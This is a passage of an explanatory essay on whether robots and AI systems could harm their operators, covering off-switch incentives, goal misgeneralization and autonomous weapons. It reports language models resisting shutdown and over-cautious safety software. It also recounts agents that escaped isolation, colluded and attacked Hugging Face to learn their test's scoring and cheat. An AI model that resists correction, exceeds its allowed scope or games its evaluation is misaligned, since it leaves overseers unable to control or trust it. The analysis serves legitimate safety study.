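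A robot can also do damage through an action nobody asked for. If a 3.5-kilogram vacuum drives off the top of a staircase 2.5 metres high, the fall releases about 86 joules, more than 500 times the energy it has while driving. A planner that picks the wrong direction can therefore cause an impact with far more energy than the motors could supply. A maker who adds a general model can keep the Roomba's stair sensors and let their signal stop the wheels regardless of the model's plan, just as Escape overrides Cruise.

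A rule like this depends on a sensor that can detect the danger. A sensor can measure the drop at the edge of a stair, but no simple sensor can detect that a particular child has a nut allergy.

### Hazards that collision and force limits miss

*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, September 2026) sorts the hazards of versatile robots into three groups: contextual hazards, which depend on the situation as well as the robot's movements; misalignment, in which a robot violates people's values even though its user meant well; and adversarial actors, who misuse a robot or attack its software. The paper is a classification and a research agenda, so it doesn't measure how often any of these hazards occurs.

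Sinha and colleagues' main criticism of existing methods concerns context. Engineers have traditionally defined safety by listing physical states that a robot must never enter. If x(t) is the state of the robot and its surroundings at time t, and U is the set of unsafe states, the requirement is:

x(t) ∉ U for every t

The set of unsafe states, U, might contain every state in which an arm presses on a person with more than the permitted force. Engineers have well-developed methods for keeping a robot out of U when it is precisely defined, and these have worked on drones, self-driving cars and other machines.

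Suppose a robot hands a bowl of blueberries to a one-year-old. It moves slowly, touches nobody and never enters U. The child could choke if the blueberries haven't been cut, even though the arm's path and force are the same either way. Sinha and colleagues give other examples, such as leaving a blanket on a space heater or mixing bleach and ammonia while cleaning a kitchen. Nobody could list all such cases in advance, and the harm may come long after the robot has finished moving.

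A Roomba avoids most of these hazards because it never handles food or chemicals. A versatile robot encounters them in its normal work, so they would usually count as accidents during intended use, not as repurposing. They show that a robot with more abilities can hurt people in more ways without any hostile aim, but they don't show that a robot is likely to turn on people.

Misalignment covers a wide range of behaviour. A robot may make a good plan but crush a bag of crisps while picking it up, or its movements may contradict its stated plan. Sinha and colleagues also include rude gestures and, at the extreme, robots that seek power or deceive people. Crushing the crisps is poor control, while deception would be much closer to the self-initiated departure that Jones and Brooks consider implausible, so evidence of poor control is not evidence of deception.

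The classification divides threats from adversarial actors into misuse of a robot's normal abilities and attacks on its software. Sinha and colleagues point out that many AI models that control robots are too large to run entirely on the robot, so they depend on remote computers. Unlike a Roomba with two rules, such a robot needs a permanent connection, which an intruder might exploit.

They also argue that hardware limits how safe any software can make a robot. A robot with no sense of smell can't detect spoiled milk before serving it, however much its model knows about milk. They recommend soft materials and better touch sensors, which would reduce injuries even if the software failed.

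Since nobody can list every hazard, Sinha and colleagues suggest that the safety software may itself need broad knowledge to recognise dangerous situations its designers never considered. That software could also make mistakes, including stopping the robot when nothing is wrong. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* calls this excessive caution "overcompliance". A kitchen robot that refused to hand anyone a knife would prevent some injuries, but its owner might switch off the safety software to cook dinner.

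## Whether a narrow goal can lead a machine to harm people

A kitchen robot could harm a one-year-old by serving uncut blueberries because it lacks the knowledge its job requires. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, worry about a machine that hurts people because it is very good at its job. Their concern is a serious objection to the single-purpose argument because it applies even if the machine has only one purpose and never abandons it.

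According to Omohundro and Russell, a machine can pursue other things that help it reach its goal, so a narrow goal doesn't guarantee narrow behaviour. Researchers call these other things instrumental goals, and the standard example is staying switched on.

### A chess robot and a coffee robot

Omohundro (2008) argued that, without special precautions, a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

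He explained why in a lecture that March, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). By his definition, an intelligent system takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. Suppose its goal is to play chess and it can predict the effects of its actions. It would play no more chess if someone unplugged it, so it gives that future a very low value and prefers actions that prevent it. More computing power would improve its chess, so it has a reason to acquire more. It also has a reason to protect its goal from changes, because a later version with a different goal might stop playing.

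None of this requires a programmed survival instinct. In *Why There Will Be A Robot Uprising*, Tucker quotes a later paper in which Omohundro argues that a robot has a reason to stop a roboticist permanently if it predicts that the roboticist will keep trying to unplug it.

In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016), Stuart Russell wrote that a robot that fetches coffee would have a strong incentive to disable its off switch, or even to exterminate anyone who might interfere. He called Hollywood's theory of spontaneously evil machines "just silly". The robot in his example protects itself only because it can't deliver the coffee once it is off.

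In Moscow in July 2022, a chess robot lunged when its seven-year-old opponent moved too quickly, and it grabbed and broke the child's finger. The New European's *We need to prepare for the robot revolution* suggests a glitch was the cause. If so, this was an accident during intended use, and it does not support Omohundro's argument that a narrow goal can lead a machine to harm people, because breaking the finger did not help the robot play chess.

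### When disabling the switch pays

Suppose a delivered coffee is worth 1 to the robot and nothing else has any value. There is a 0.1 chance that someone will switch the robot off on the way. It can disable the switch first, at a cost of 0.02. The expected values are:

Leave the switch alone: (1 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.90

Disable the switch: 1 − 0.02 = 0.98

A robot that always picks the higher number disables the switch. If V is the value of the task, p the chance that someone switches the robot off, and c the cost of preventing this, then prevention pays whenever:

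p × V > c

If p is only 0.01, leaving the switch alone yields 0.99, so the robot does that. Russell described a similar model in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, an online exchange among AI researchers. In his version, the robot has a button that switches off the human, and he said the robot would press it however small the chance of interference. This is true only if pressing the button has no downside for the robot.

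The person's welfare has no value in this calculation. Suppose the robot could also stop the person by force, with a penalty of 0.05. Force would yield 0.95, so the robot would still disable the switch. But if engineers made the switch impossible to disable and changed nothing else, force would become its best option, because 0.95 is more than 0.90. A tamper-proof switch is therefore not enough if the robot can still reach the person who would press it.

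The incentive also grows with the length of the task. Suppose the robot has to deliver 100 coffees, and before each delivery there is a 0.1 chance that someone will switch it off permanently. If it leaves the switch alone, it delivers about 9 coffees on average (0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹⁰⁰). If it disables the switch at the start, it delivers all 100, for a total value of 99.98. The gain from disabling the switch rises from 0.08 for one coffee to about 91 for a hundred.

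### What a machine needs before the calculation applies

A machine can only reason this way if it has:

1. a model of its off switch, so that it can predict that pressing the switch will end the task
2. a model of people, so that it can predict that someone may press it
3. planning over that model, so that it compares the results of different actions before choosing one
4. an action that affects the switch or the person

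Omohundro similarly limited his reasoning to systems with at least some ability to model and reason about the future effects of their actions.

An ordinary chess program doesn't meet this condition. It searches through board positions, none of which represents a power cable, so it cannot consider a plan to protect the cable, even if it plays better than any human. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University, is sceptical of Omohundro's claims about existing kinds of goal-seeking systems.

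| What the machine needs | Robot vacuum with Cruise and Escape | Warehouse robot that plans routes | Robot run by a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of its off switch | no | usually no | yes, from its training data |
| Model of people | no | as moving obstacles | yes, though often unreliable |
| Planning over that model | no | routes only | possible |
| Action that affects the switch or the person | bumping into feet | blocking or hitting someone | depends on its body and software |

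The two-rule vacuum can't make the calculation. Many newer vacuums build a map of walls and furniture and plan a path across it, but the map normally doesn't include the button on the machine's lid.

A warehouse robot may predict where a walking person will be in a few seconds so that it can go round them, but it still has no reason to keep that person from pressing its stop button. If workers in one aisle often press the button, though, and the route planner records only that the aisle is slow, the robot would start avoiding the aisle, and therefore the people who stop it, even though it has no model of the button. This would be harmless in most warehouses.

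The same thing could happen in a robot that learns by trial and error, such as the hypothetical mower that learned to chase people off the lawn. The robot only needs to keep whatever behaviour led to fewer interruptions, without working out in advance that people will interrupt it. It could therefore reach a similar result with less knowledge than the planning robot the list describes, though it would need many more attempts.

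A general-purpose model could meet all four conditions, because it has learned from its training data what off switches are and why people press them. But it may not apply this knowledge well. In Butter-Bench, none of the language models detected that the person waiting for butter had left his desk. Nobody builds such a model just to maximise coffee deliveries, so the arithmetic alone isn't enough to predict what it will do.

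### Pinker, LeCun and Brooks

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, thinks people who fear a robot takeover are projecting a "parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), he said that what you want and how to get it are "two logically independent questions". A machine could therefore be extremely intelligent without wanting to dominate anyone.

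In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), Russell agrees that intelligence doesn't determine a machine's final goal. He points out that a better self-driving car doesn't start refusing to drive to certain addresses. But he thinks Pinker overlooks subgoals. A robot sent to fetch coffee would disable its off switch even with no desire to dominate, because that makes the delivery more likely.

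Pinker's argument is a good reply to the claim that intelligence automatically brings a lust for power, but not to the switch calculation, in which only coffee has value.

Pinker also argued that the "culture of safety in advanced societies" will deal with any serious risks. Russell replied that such a culture consists of people pointing out how things could fail and finding ways to prevent those failures. Safety engineering has made many machines less dangerous, but only after engineers took the hazards seriously.

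Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, made the more practical reply in the online debate that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it no longer has a reason to protect itself, and you can turn it off. This is right for a single errand. But a robot with a standing order to keep a house clean always has a reason to protect itself, as the example with 100 coffees suggests.

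LeCun also expects designers to build safeguards into a machine's objective. In the single-coffee example, an extra penalty of more than 0.08 for disabling the switch would make the robot leave it alone. But if the penalty covered only the switch, stopping the person by force would still yield 0.95. The designer would also have to penalise using force, locking the door and every other way of preventing an interruption. Russell doubts that people can specify an objective completely enough for this.

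Brooks raised a different objection, which Russell quotes. Brooks thought no program could be clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of goals people had given it "without understanding the ways in which it was causing problems" for those people. Russell replied that a machine may understand that it is causing problems but have no reason to avoid them, because its goal doesn't require it to.

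Russell's argument is stronger than Brooks's, because a machine could understand what people want and still harm them. A burglar knows that his victims don't want to lose their jewellery, and he uses that knowledge to find out where they hide it. But Brooks was right that a machine needs to understand people well before it can outwit them, and most robots now in homes and factories don't understand people that well.

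### A robot that isn't sure what people want

Russell's remedy is to build a machine that tries to satisfy people's preferences without being certain what they are, so it has to learn about them from what people do. If someone reaches for the off switch, that is evidence that the machine is about to do something they don't want.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) analyses mathematically whether a robot would let a person switch it off. In its model, the robot can act without permission, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person decide whether to switch the robot off.

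For example, suppose a robot estimates a 60% chance that its owner wants coffee, which would make a delivery worth 1, and a 40% chance that coffee would be unwelcome, which would make it worth −1. Switching off is worth 0. If the robot goes ahead regardless, the expected value is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If it lets the owner switch it off, it makes the good delivery and avoids the bad one, so a working switch raises the expected value to (0.6 × 1) + (0.4 × 0) = 0.6.

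This result depends on the owner deciding sensibly. If he tossed a coin, letting him decide would be worth only 0.1, and the robot would do better to ignore him. The advantage also disappears if the robot becomes certain that the delivery is welcome, because it then no longer expects to learn anything from the owner, and it would be most dangerous if that certainty were mistaken.

Even a robot that is suitably uncertain about what people want may have trouble working it out from their behaviour. Russell acknowledges that people are irrational and inconsistent, and that different people want different things.

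### Drexler's bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that people don't need open-ended agents to get the benefits of advanced AI. They could instead use a collection of AI services, each of which would do a bounded task with limited time and resources, deliver a result and stop. One service might design a robot part, another might test the design, and people could decide whether to build it.

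Drexler's proposal affects the switch calculation by keeping tasks short and limiting what each system can do. A service with one coffee to deliver has little to gain from disabling its switch, and a service that only designs a coffee machine can't stop anyone by force. This extends the single-purpose argument to systems far more capable than a Roomba. Together they may have broad skills, but each has a limited job.

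The writer Gwern Branwen had already argued against this kind of solution in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He thought systems that choose their own actions would outperform those that only give people answers, partly because they can gather the information they need and learn from the results. If he is right, companies would have a commercial reason to build agents rather than bounded systems, whereas Jones expects the market to keep robots simple.

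A group of bounded services could still behave like an open-ended agent if one service planned the work and the others carried out its plans without a person checking them. So Drexler's proposal depends both on how people connect the services and on each one's limits.

Both sides have a point about the market. Someone who wants a clean floor has little reason to pay for an agent that makes open-ended plans, but a company that wants to automate a researcher's whole job will find a single bounded service rather limiting.

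### Keeping the skill but pursuing the wrong goal

Russell's coffee robot has exactly the goal its makers gave it, but a machine that learns from training can end up with a goal its makers did not intend. In goal misgeneralization, a system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. This can happen when two goals lead to the same behaviour throughout training, so the system's behaviour there does not reveal which one it has learned.

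Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. They rewarded an AI system for getting the coin, which was always at the far right end of the training levels. When they put the coin elsewhere, the system often ignored it and continued to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles skilfully. It had apparently learned to go to the end rather than to get the coin.

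The failure became much rarer when the researchers placed the coin elsewhere in a small share of the training levels. Developers can fix the problem this way once someone has noticed it, but it's harder to know in advance which two things always occur together in a robot's training data.

Later in 2022, Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind described a system that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, it learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it kept following and lost points.

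More recent work has looked for better training methods. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) found that training on randomly chosen mazes could produce the problem. Methods that concentrate on mazes where the system falls furthest short of the best possible score prevented it more reliably, though not always. The experiments used simple simulated worlds, so they don't show how often the problem occurs in robots.

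A hospital robot could make a similar mistake. Suppose its makers train it to bring medicine to the newest patient, who is always in the bed nearest the door during training. It might learn to go to that bed instead. In a hospital with a different layout, it might then navigate the corridors perfectly but take a powerful drug to the wrong person. It could do this without any model of its off switch and without choosing to harm anyone.

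### Tests of current models

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026) and Palisade Research's *Technical Report* describe experiments in which some language models sometimes interfered with their own shutdown while doing a task, including one that was controlling a physical robot dog. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined one model's reasoning in a similar software test and concluded that the model was misguidedly trying to finish what it took to be its main task. The resistance disappeared when the instructions clearly gave shutdown priority, but Palisade found that explicit instructions didn't eliminate it in simulated trials of the robot dog.

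Google DeepMind's explanation makes the behaviour look less like a survival instinct, but it fits Russell's argument quite well. His coffee robot has no survival instinct either, and it interferes with its off switch only to finish its task. The explanation also suggests that clear instructions can help, at least with some models.

### The Hugging Face incident

The best evidence that AI agents may go beyond a bounded task comes from an incident in July 2026, when agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let outside researchers investigate, from Redwood Research and from METR, which evaluates AI systems. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

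OpenAI had given each agent one task from a test of hacking skill. The agent was supposed to break into a particular piece of software in a specified way, working alone. The task did not include attacking an outside company. The test's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into in the specified way, so many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible.

About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. About 700 of these joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues also looked at 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before the attack began, and found that over 90% of them quickly joined in.

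The agents seem to have acted mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could pass by cheating. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scoring system. That figure is approximate because Wijk and colleagues used AI to sort the agents' reasons and didn't have time to check the results carefully.

Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One refused to take part and a few others limited what they did, but such doubts rarely changed the agents' behaviour. One agent reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried to.

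This is close to what Omohundro and Russell predicted. The agents had a narrow task, and they attacked an outside company, Hugging Face, because they thought it might help them get a passing score. They didn't need a desire to dominate to do this, so Pinker's reply doesn't rule out this kind of harm.

But the incident doesn't fit a simple theory of self-preservation. Some agents risked failing their own tasks, or ended their own runs early, to get information for the others. In the sample of 100, 21 listed helping their peers or the group among their reasons. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain this, but Wijk and colleagues were not asked to look into it.

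Several features of the test probably made the behaviour more likely. The agents had already been told to hack something, though not Hugging Face, and the impossible tasks encouraged them to look for ways to cheat. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI described as highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, but OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. An agent given an ordinary task, such as booking a train ticket, might behave very differently.

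Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, which were too long for people to read in full. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

The incident doesn't refute Drexler, because the agents were general-purpose systems given a bounded assignment, not bounded services in his sense. Their limits were in their instructions and in the software meant to isolate them, and both failed. Similarly, the single-purpose argument is sound for a Roomba whose controller can't represent anything outside its job, but it doesn't apply to a general-purpose model just because its current job is small.

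### Whether a robot has done anything comparable

All the agents in the Hugging Face incident were software, and nobody was physically injured. No comparable case involving a robot seems to be on public record. The nearest is Palisade's laboratory demonstration, in which one robot dog resisted its own shutdown, whereas the Hugging Face incident involved hundreds of agents attacking an outside target. The videos of humanoids hitting people don't show that any of those robots had adopted a new goal.

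This is weak evidence that a narrow goal can't lead a machine to harm people, since few robots have run on capable general-purpose models for long. Current robots also have practical limits that software agents don't. For example, GPT-6 Astra is slow with a robot arm. Those limits may not last as the models become faster and better at controlling robots.

A general-purpose model could also do harm without moving the robot it controls. A robot vacuum's weak motors limit only the physical harm it can do. If a company gave the vacuum a capable model with unrestricted network access, the model could in principle attack another company's computers over the internet.

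## The argument that machines built to harm are the likelier danger to their operators

A robot vacuum needs a capable AI model and an open network connection before it can do much damage, and even then it can't hit anyone hard, whereas an armed robot can kill people as soon as someone loads it. The technology site Hackaday, writing about a 2016 United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons, argued that the first AI to kill a person will probably be one built to kill. The site considered it much more practical for a machine to tell friend from foe than to conclude on its own that it should exterminate humanity.

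The Future of Life Institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* describes two ways AI could become dangerous. In one, a machine with a beneficial goal finds a destructive way to reach it, as in Russell's coffee robot example. In the other, people program a machine, such as an autonomous weapon, to do something devastating. Because an enemy would try to disable such weapons, their designers would make them extremely difficult to turn off, and people "could plausibly lose control". The institute thinks this risk exists even with narrow AI and grows as machines become more intelligent and autonomous. Its more general overview, *Artificial Intelligence*, adds that militaries could lose control of a high-performing system designed to do harm.

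In *Come in humans, your time is up* (1997), Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at Reading University, had already connected the danger to arms races. He imagined a defence system that answers an attack with missiles or pilotless planes without waiting for a human. If the system were intelligent, it might fire first, particularly if the enemy had an intelligent system too. He expected the objection that people could always switch it off, and replied that switching off "our side's machines" would leave that side very vulnerable.

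Warwick went on to predict that humans would be enslaved and perhaps kept as pets. In *Cyborg off his Christmas tree*, Colton (2000) and the committee of Britain's biggest AI society complained that Warwick distorted the field's image, and likened such forecasters to astrologers. The complaint is fair when applied to his predictions about slavery, but his argument about arms races doesn't depend on them.

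None of these writers calculated how often a weapon would harm its own side, or compared it with a household robot. Their reasoning can be set out as four premises:

1. The machine can already harm people.
2. Only its choice of target has to fail for it to harm the wrong people.
3. Its designers make it resist interference, so its operators may be unable to stop it.
4. Training a machine to do harm may make it more harmful in other ways.

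The premise about training applies only to machines that learn, and the evidence for it comes from separate experiments on AI models. The other three premises concern the weapon itself.

### Whether only the choice of target has to fail

The premise that the machine can already harm people is true of any working weapon. For example, SWORDS, a remotely controlled ground robot that the US Army sent to Iraq in 2007, could carry a machine gun, a grenade launcher or anti-tank rockets. But a machine that can harm people can't necessarily reach its operator. The roboticist Noel Sharkey writes in *Killing Made Easy* that pilots at an air force base in Nevada fly armed drones thousands of miles away. A drone over Afghanistan can't hit its pilot, although it could hit the ground crew or soldiers from its own side.

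Unlike a Roomba that follows two rules, an autonomous weapon can detect people, has the means to hurt them and is programmed to cause harm, so only its targeting rule protects its operators.

That rule can be very crude. South Korea's Super aEgis II, a sentry gun, finds and tracks people with infrared cameras. Hackaday notes that its job is easier because nobody is allowed in the demilitarized zone it watches. A gun there could treat every person as a target, but then it would also shoot a mechanic who walked into the zone to repair it. The gun could reportedly have been fully autonomous, but the South Korean government chose to keep a human in control of it.

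Sharkey doubts that machines can reliably tell fighters from civilians. Their sensors may show that something is a person, but there is no definition of a civilian precise enough to program. An army's own soldiers are easier to identify because it can give them radio tags. That doubt is therefore more worrying for civilians than for operators, at least while the tags work.

How much else has to fail before a faulty weapon harms its operators depends on the kind of human control. Paul Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) distinguishes three kinds. A semi-autonomous weapon waits for a person's approval before each attack. A supervised one attacks unless a person intervenes. With a fully autonomous one, nobody can intervene in time.

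Suppose the software wrongly selects a friendly soldier in 1 of every 1,000 attacks, and the person who approves the attacks misses 1 in 20 of these errors. The weapon would then attack a friendly soldier once in 20,000 attacks. If that person gets bored and misses half of the errors, the rate rises to once in 2,000. These figures are invented, but participants in the UN meeting did worry that someone with a small and repetitive role would come to rely on the machine's judgement.

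A mistake also does more damage the longer it lasts. Scharre defines a system's "damage potential" as the harm it could do before a human corrects it. A gun that fires 10 rounds a second would fire 50 before a supervisor who took five seconds to react could stop it. In the worst case, which Scharre calls "mass fratricide", an autonomous weapon would keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition, and others of the same type might do so at the same time.

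He was writing about potential weapons, since autonomous weapons generally did not exist in 2016, and he assumed they would work properly under most conditions. He also accepted that people make fatal mistakes in war. But he argued that removing the person who can halt an attack could make a failure much worse.

### Whether operators could switch it off

A weapon can resist an enemy's commands without resisting its owner's. If an army encrypts the radio link to its sentry guns, the guns can reject a false order to stop and still obey a real one.

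Jamming creates a harder problem, because it blocks the army's signals as well. Designers have to choose what a sentry does when it loses its link. If it stops, an enemy with a powerful enough transmitter can disable every sentry. If it keeps operating, its operators can't recall it until the jamming ends. An army that expects heavy jamming has a strong reason to let the weapon keep operating, so the Future of Life Institute's concern is most plausible for weapons meant to fight a technically capable enemy.

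Even then, the designers could set the weapon to shut down after a time limit, and it will eventually run out of fuel or ammunition anyway. Militaries also have good reasons to keep control. CNAS (2021), the Washington think tank where Scharre works, proposed principles for autonomous weapons, partly to reduce the chance of losing control.

SWORDS was easy to interfere with. Sharkey repeats a joke among US Special Forces that it was a "Taliban Re-supply Vehicle", because fighters could wait for it to roll past, tip it over and turn its gun on American troops.

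In Warwick's version, the operators can reach the switch but don't dare use it because the enemy's machines are still running, so the danger exists even if the switch works. Better engineering wouldn't solve this, but an agreement with the enemy might. The operators still have some room for caution, since an army could switch off one faulty sentry without giving up its whole defence. The problem would be far worse if every sentry had the same fault.

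### Four meanings of "turning on its operators"

People use this phrase for very different events. Suppose an army puts an autonomous sentry gun at the gate of a base.

In a malfunction, a part or a piece of software fails and the gun shoots someone it never selected as a target. For example, a faulty motor might swing the barrel towards the guardhouse while the gun is firing. SWORDS may have had a milder fault. Sharkey cites an army official who said its gun began to move when it shouldn't have, soon after someone first switched the robot on. As far as Sharkey could tell, the army never used the robot in action.

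In a case of mistaken identity, every part works but the software classifies a returning patrol as the enemy. Snow on the soldiers' uniforms might be enough to cause the error.

An enemy might break into the sentry's software and change its list of targets, or mislead its sensors, for instance by copying the radio tags so that the army has to stop relying on them.

In a self-initiated attack, the sentry's own learning or planning leads it to shoot an operator without misidentifying him and with no enemy involved.

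| Meaning | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Malfunction | a machine that can already harm people |
| Mistaken identity | the same, and a wrong choice of target |
| Enemy interference | the same, and an enemy who can change or mislead the choice of target |
| Self-initiated attack | a machine that can already harm people, and learning or planning that favours an attack on its operators |

Any of these attacks could begin without resistance to interference, but such resistance affects how long they last. It should also make enemy interference less likely, because a sentry that is hard to switch off is probably also hard to hijack. The same design could therefore protect operators from the enemy but leave them unable to stop a sentry that attacks them because of a software error.

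A self-initiated attack needs much more than the others. A sentry with fixed rules can't learn that shooting its operator would be useful. The machine would have to be able to plan or learn, and it would need a reason to attack, such as a goal that its operators obstruct or harmful behaviour that had generalised from its training.

Scharre lists the possible causes of mass fratricide as hacking, enemy manipulation, unexpected interactions with the environment, and malfunctions or software errors. None of these requires the machine to be hostile to its operators. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), calls for more attention to harmful failures that nobody has anticipated. The built-to-harm argument is strongest for these ordinary failures.

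### A million vacuums and a thousand sentries

An example with invented figures shows how much the ability to kill matters. Suppose there are a million robot vacuums and a thousand armed sentries, and assume for now that someone is always within reach of each machine. Each machine runs for 300 hours a year and has one serious fault every 10,000 hours. A fault has a 1 in 10 million chance of killing someone if the machine is a vacuum and a 3 in 10 chance if it is a sentry.

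Expected deaths = machines × hours × faults per hour × chance that a fault kills

| | Vacuums | Sentries |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Total hours a year | 300,000,000 | 300,000 |
| Faults a year | 30,000 | 30 |
| Chance that a fault kills | 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.3 |
| Expected deaths a year | 0.003 | 9 |

The vacuums have a thousand times as many faults, but the sentries kill 3,000 times as many people. At these rates, the vacuums would kill one person about every 333 years.

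The result depends heavily on how often operators stand within range. If the sentries' operators are in range for only part of the 300 hours, the expected deaths fall in proportion:

| Share of running time with an operator in range | Time in range per sentry | Expected operator deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 300 hours | 9 |
| 10% | 30 hours | 0.9 |
| 1% | 3 hours | 0.09 |
| 0.1% | 18 minutes | 0.009 |
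| 1 in 3,000 | 6 minutes | 0.003 |

If an operator were in range for only six minutes a year, the sentries would cause as many deaths in total as the vacuums. But if each machine has one operator or owner, those deaths would fall on a thousand operators instead of a million owners, so each operator would face a thousand times an owner's risk. To be as safe as an owner, an operator could spend only about a third of a second a year in range. A drone pilot in Nevada can easily stay out of range, but this is nearly impossible for soldiers who live behind the gate, since a rifle can hit someone hundreds of metres away.

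The 0.3 is probably too high, since many faults would only stop the gun from firing. But even if just 3 faults in 1,000 killed someone, sentries with an operator always in range would cause 0.09 deaths a year, 30 times as many as the vacuums.

The equal fault rate is also unrealistic, because armies may test a weapon much more thoroughly than a company tests a vacuum. With the original 0.3 and someone always in range, the sentries would match the vacuums if they had only one fault in 30 million hours. The army would have trouble confirming such a low rate, because its thousand sentries would need a hundred years to run for 30 million hours in total, and it would replace them before then.

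Deaths could also be very uneven around an average of nine a year. If all the sentries had the same rare software error, nobody might die for nine years and then 90 people might die in one night. The calculation leaves out self-initiated attacks because nobody has a realistic rate for them.

### Singer's four conditions for a machine revolt

Peter Singer (2009), in *Gaming the Robot Revolution*, gives reasons to doubt that military robots would rebel. Singer, a defence analyst, considered what it would take for something like Skynet, the military computer network in the *Terminator* films, to take over the world. He named four conditions:

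1. The machines have a survival instinct or a will to power.
2. They are more intelligent than people but have no empathy or ethics.
3. They can fuel, repair and reproduce themselves without human help.
4. People have no useful way to override them.

He thought the machines of 2009 were far from meeting these conditions. Armies use robots so that they can lose a machine instead of a soldier, and a survival instinct would defeat that purpose. One American officer told him that when a robot dies, nobody has to write to its mother. The Global Hawk, a surveillance drone, could fly 3,000 miles, search for 24 hours and return by itself, but people still had to refuel it, repair it and update its instructions.

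This is a strong reply to Warwick's vision of machines that rule humanity but a weak one to the built-to-harm argument, because a sentry robot could mistake a patrol for the enemy without meeting any of the four conditions. A robot may not need a survival instinct even to start an attack on its own, as Russell's coffee robot illustrates. An expendable robot might give up its own safety to destroy a target, and still attack an operator who tried to call off the mission.

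Singer also raised objections to his own conditions. A superintelligent machine might find a way around each barrier, for example by blackmailing people into doing the physical work. He also didn't expect films to deter military researchers. The military had asked one robotics company whether it could design something like the Hunter-Killer robot from *Terminator*.

In the end, he thought people's growing dependence on technology they don't understand was a better guide to the future than a robot revolt. This is close to Warwick's point about the off switch. An army that can't defend itself without its machines may leave them running even after its commanders have begun to distrust them.

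### When obedience is the danger

Human Rights Watch (2012) had almost the opposite fear in *Losing Humanity*, its report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Soldiers sometimes refuse to shoot their fellow citizens, and a dictator has to worry that his troops will turn on him. Armed robots would be less likely to do either, which would make it easier for him to attack his own people.

A machine with fixed rules has none of the ambitions, conscience or family in the crowd that might turn a human soldier against a ruler. If a ruler counts as an operator, this is a good objection to the idea that a machine built to harm is especially likely to mutiny. But robots that never rebel could still shoot a dictator's bodyguards because of a software error. A rival who stole the control codes could also command them at once, without having to persuade any soldiers.

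The two fears are therefore about different victims. Human Rights Watch worried mainly about civilians, who could be in great danger from a weapon that never harmed its operators.

### Weapons with a single purpose

Many weapons are narrow machines, so the single-purpose argument and the built-to-harm argument cover some of the same machines. Sharkey is willing to call a cruise missile a robot because it can adjust its course after launch, and he says it has "a single purpose", to strike and destroy a target.

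A cruise missile fits the premises of Jones and Brooks quite well. It carries little that its task doesn't need, and it has no knowledge of people. They would be right that it won't develop a new goal, but it can still kill people where it strikes. Bundy made the same exception for a simple machine that could launch weapons of mass destruction.

The Future of Life Institute uses a heat-seeking missile to show that a machine can have a goal without being conscious, since people chased by one would hardly doubt that it had a goal. The missile is not much more sophisticated in principle than Rug Warrior's "follow-light" behaviour, but it follows heat instead of light and carries a warhead.

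A narrow purpose can even make a weapon safer for its operators. A missile normally flies away from the people who launch it and explodes once, whereas a robot sentry may stand beside its operators for months with a full magazine. Sharkey contrasts missiles with newer battlefield robots that can carry several weapons and whose commanders needn't decide in advance how to use them. That flexibility gives a robot more opportunities to attack the wrong people.

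A machine built for another purpose can also become a weapon. Sharkey reports that the first ground robot used to harm people was the MARCbot, a small robot resembling a toy truck that was built to look under vehicles for explosives. American soldiers loaded some with Claymore mines and used them to kill insurgents in alleyways. The soldiers chose the victims, so this doesn't refute Hackaday's prediction about AI, but it shows that the first robot to kill in a new way may have been built for a harmless purpose.

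### The drone that "killed" its operator

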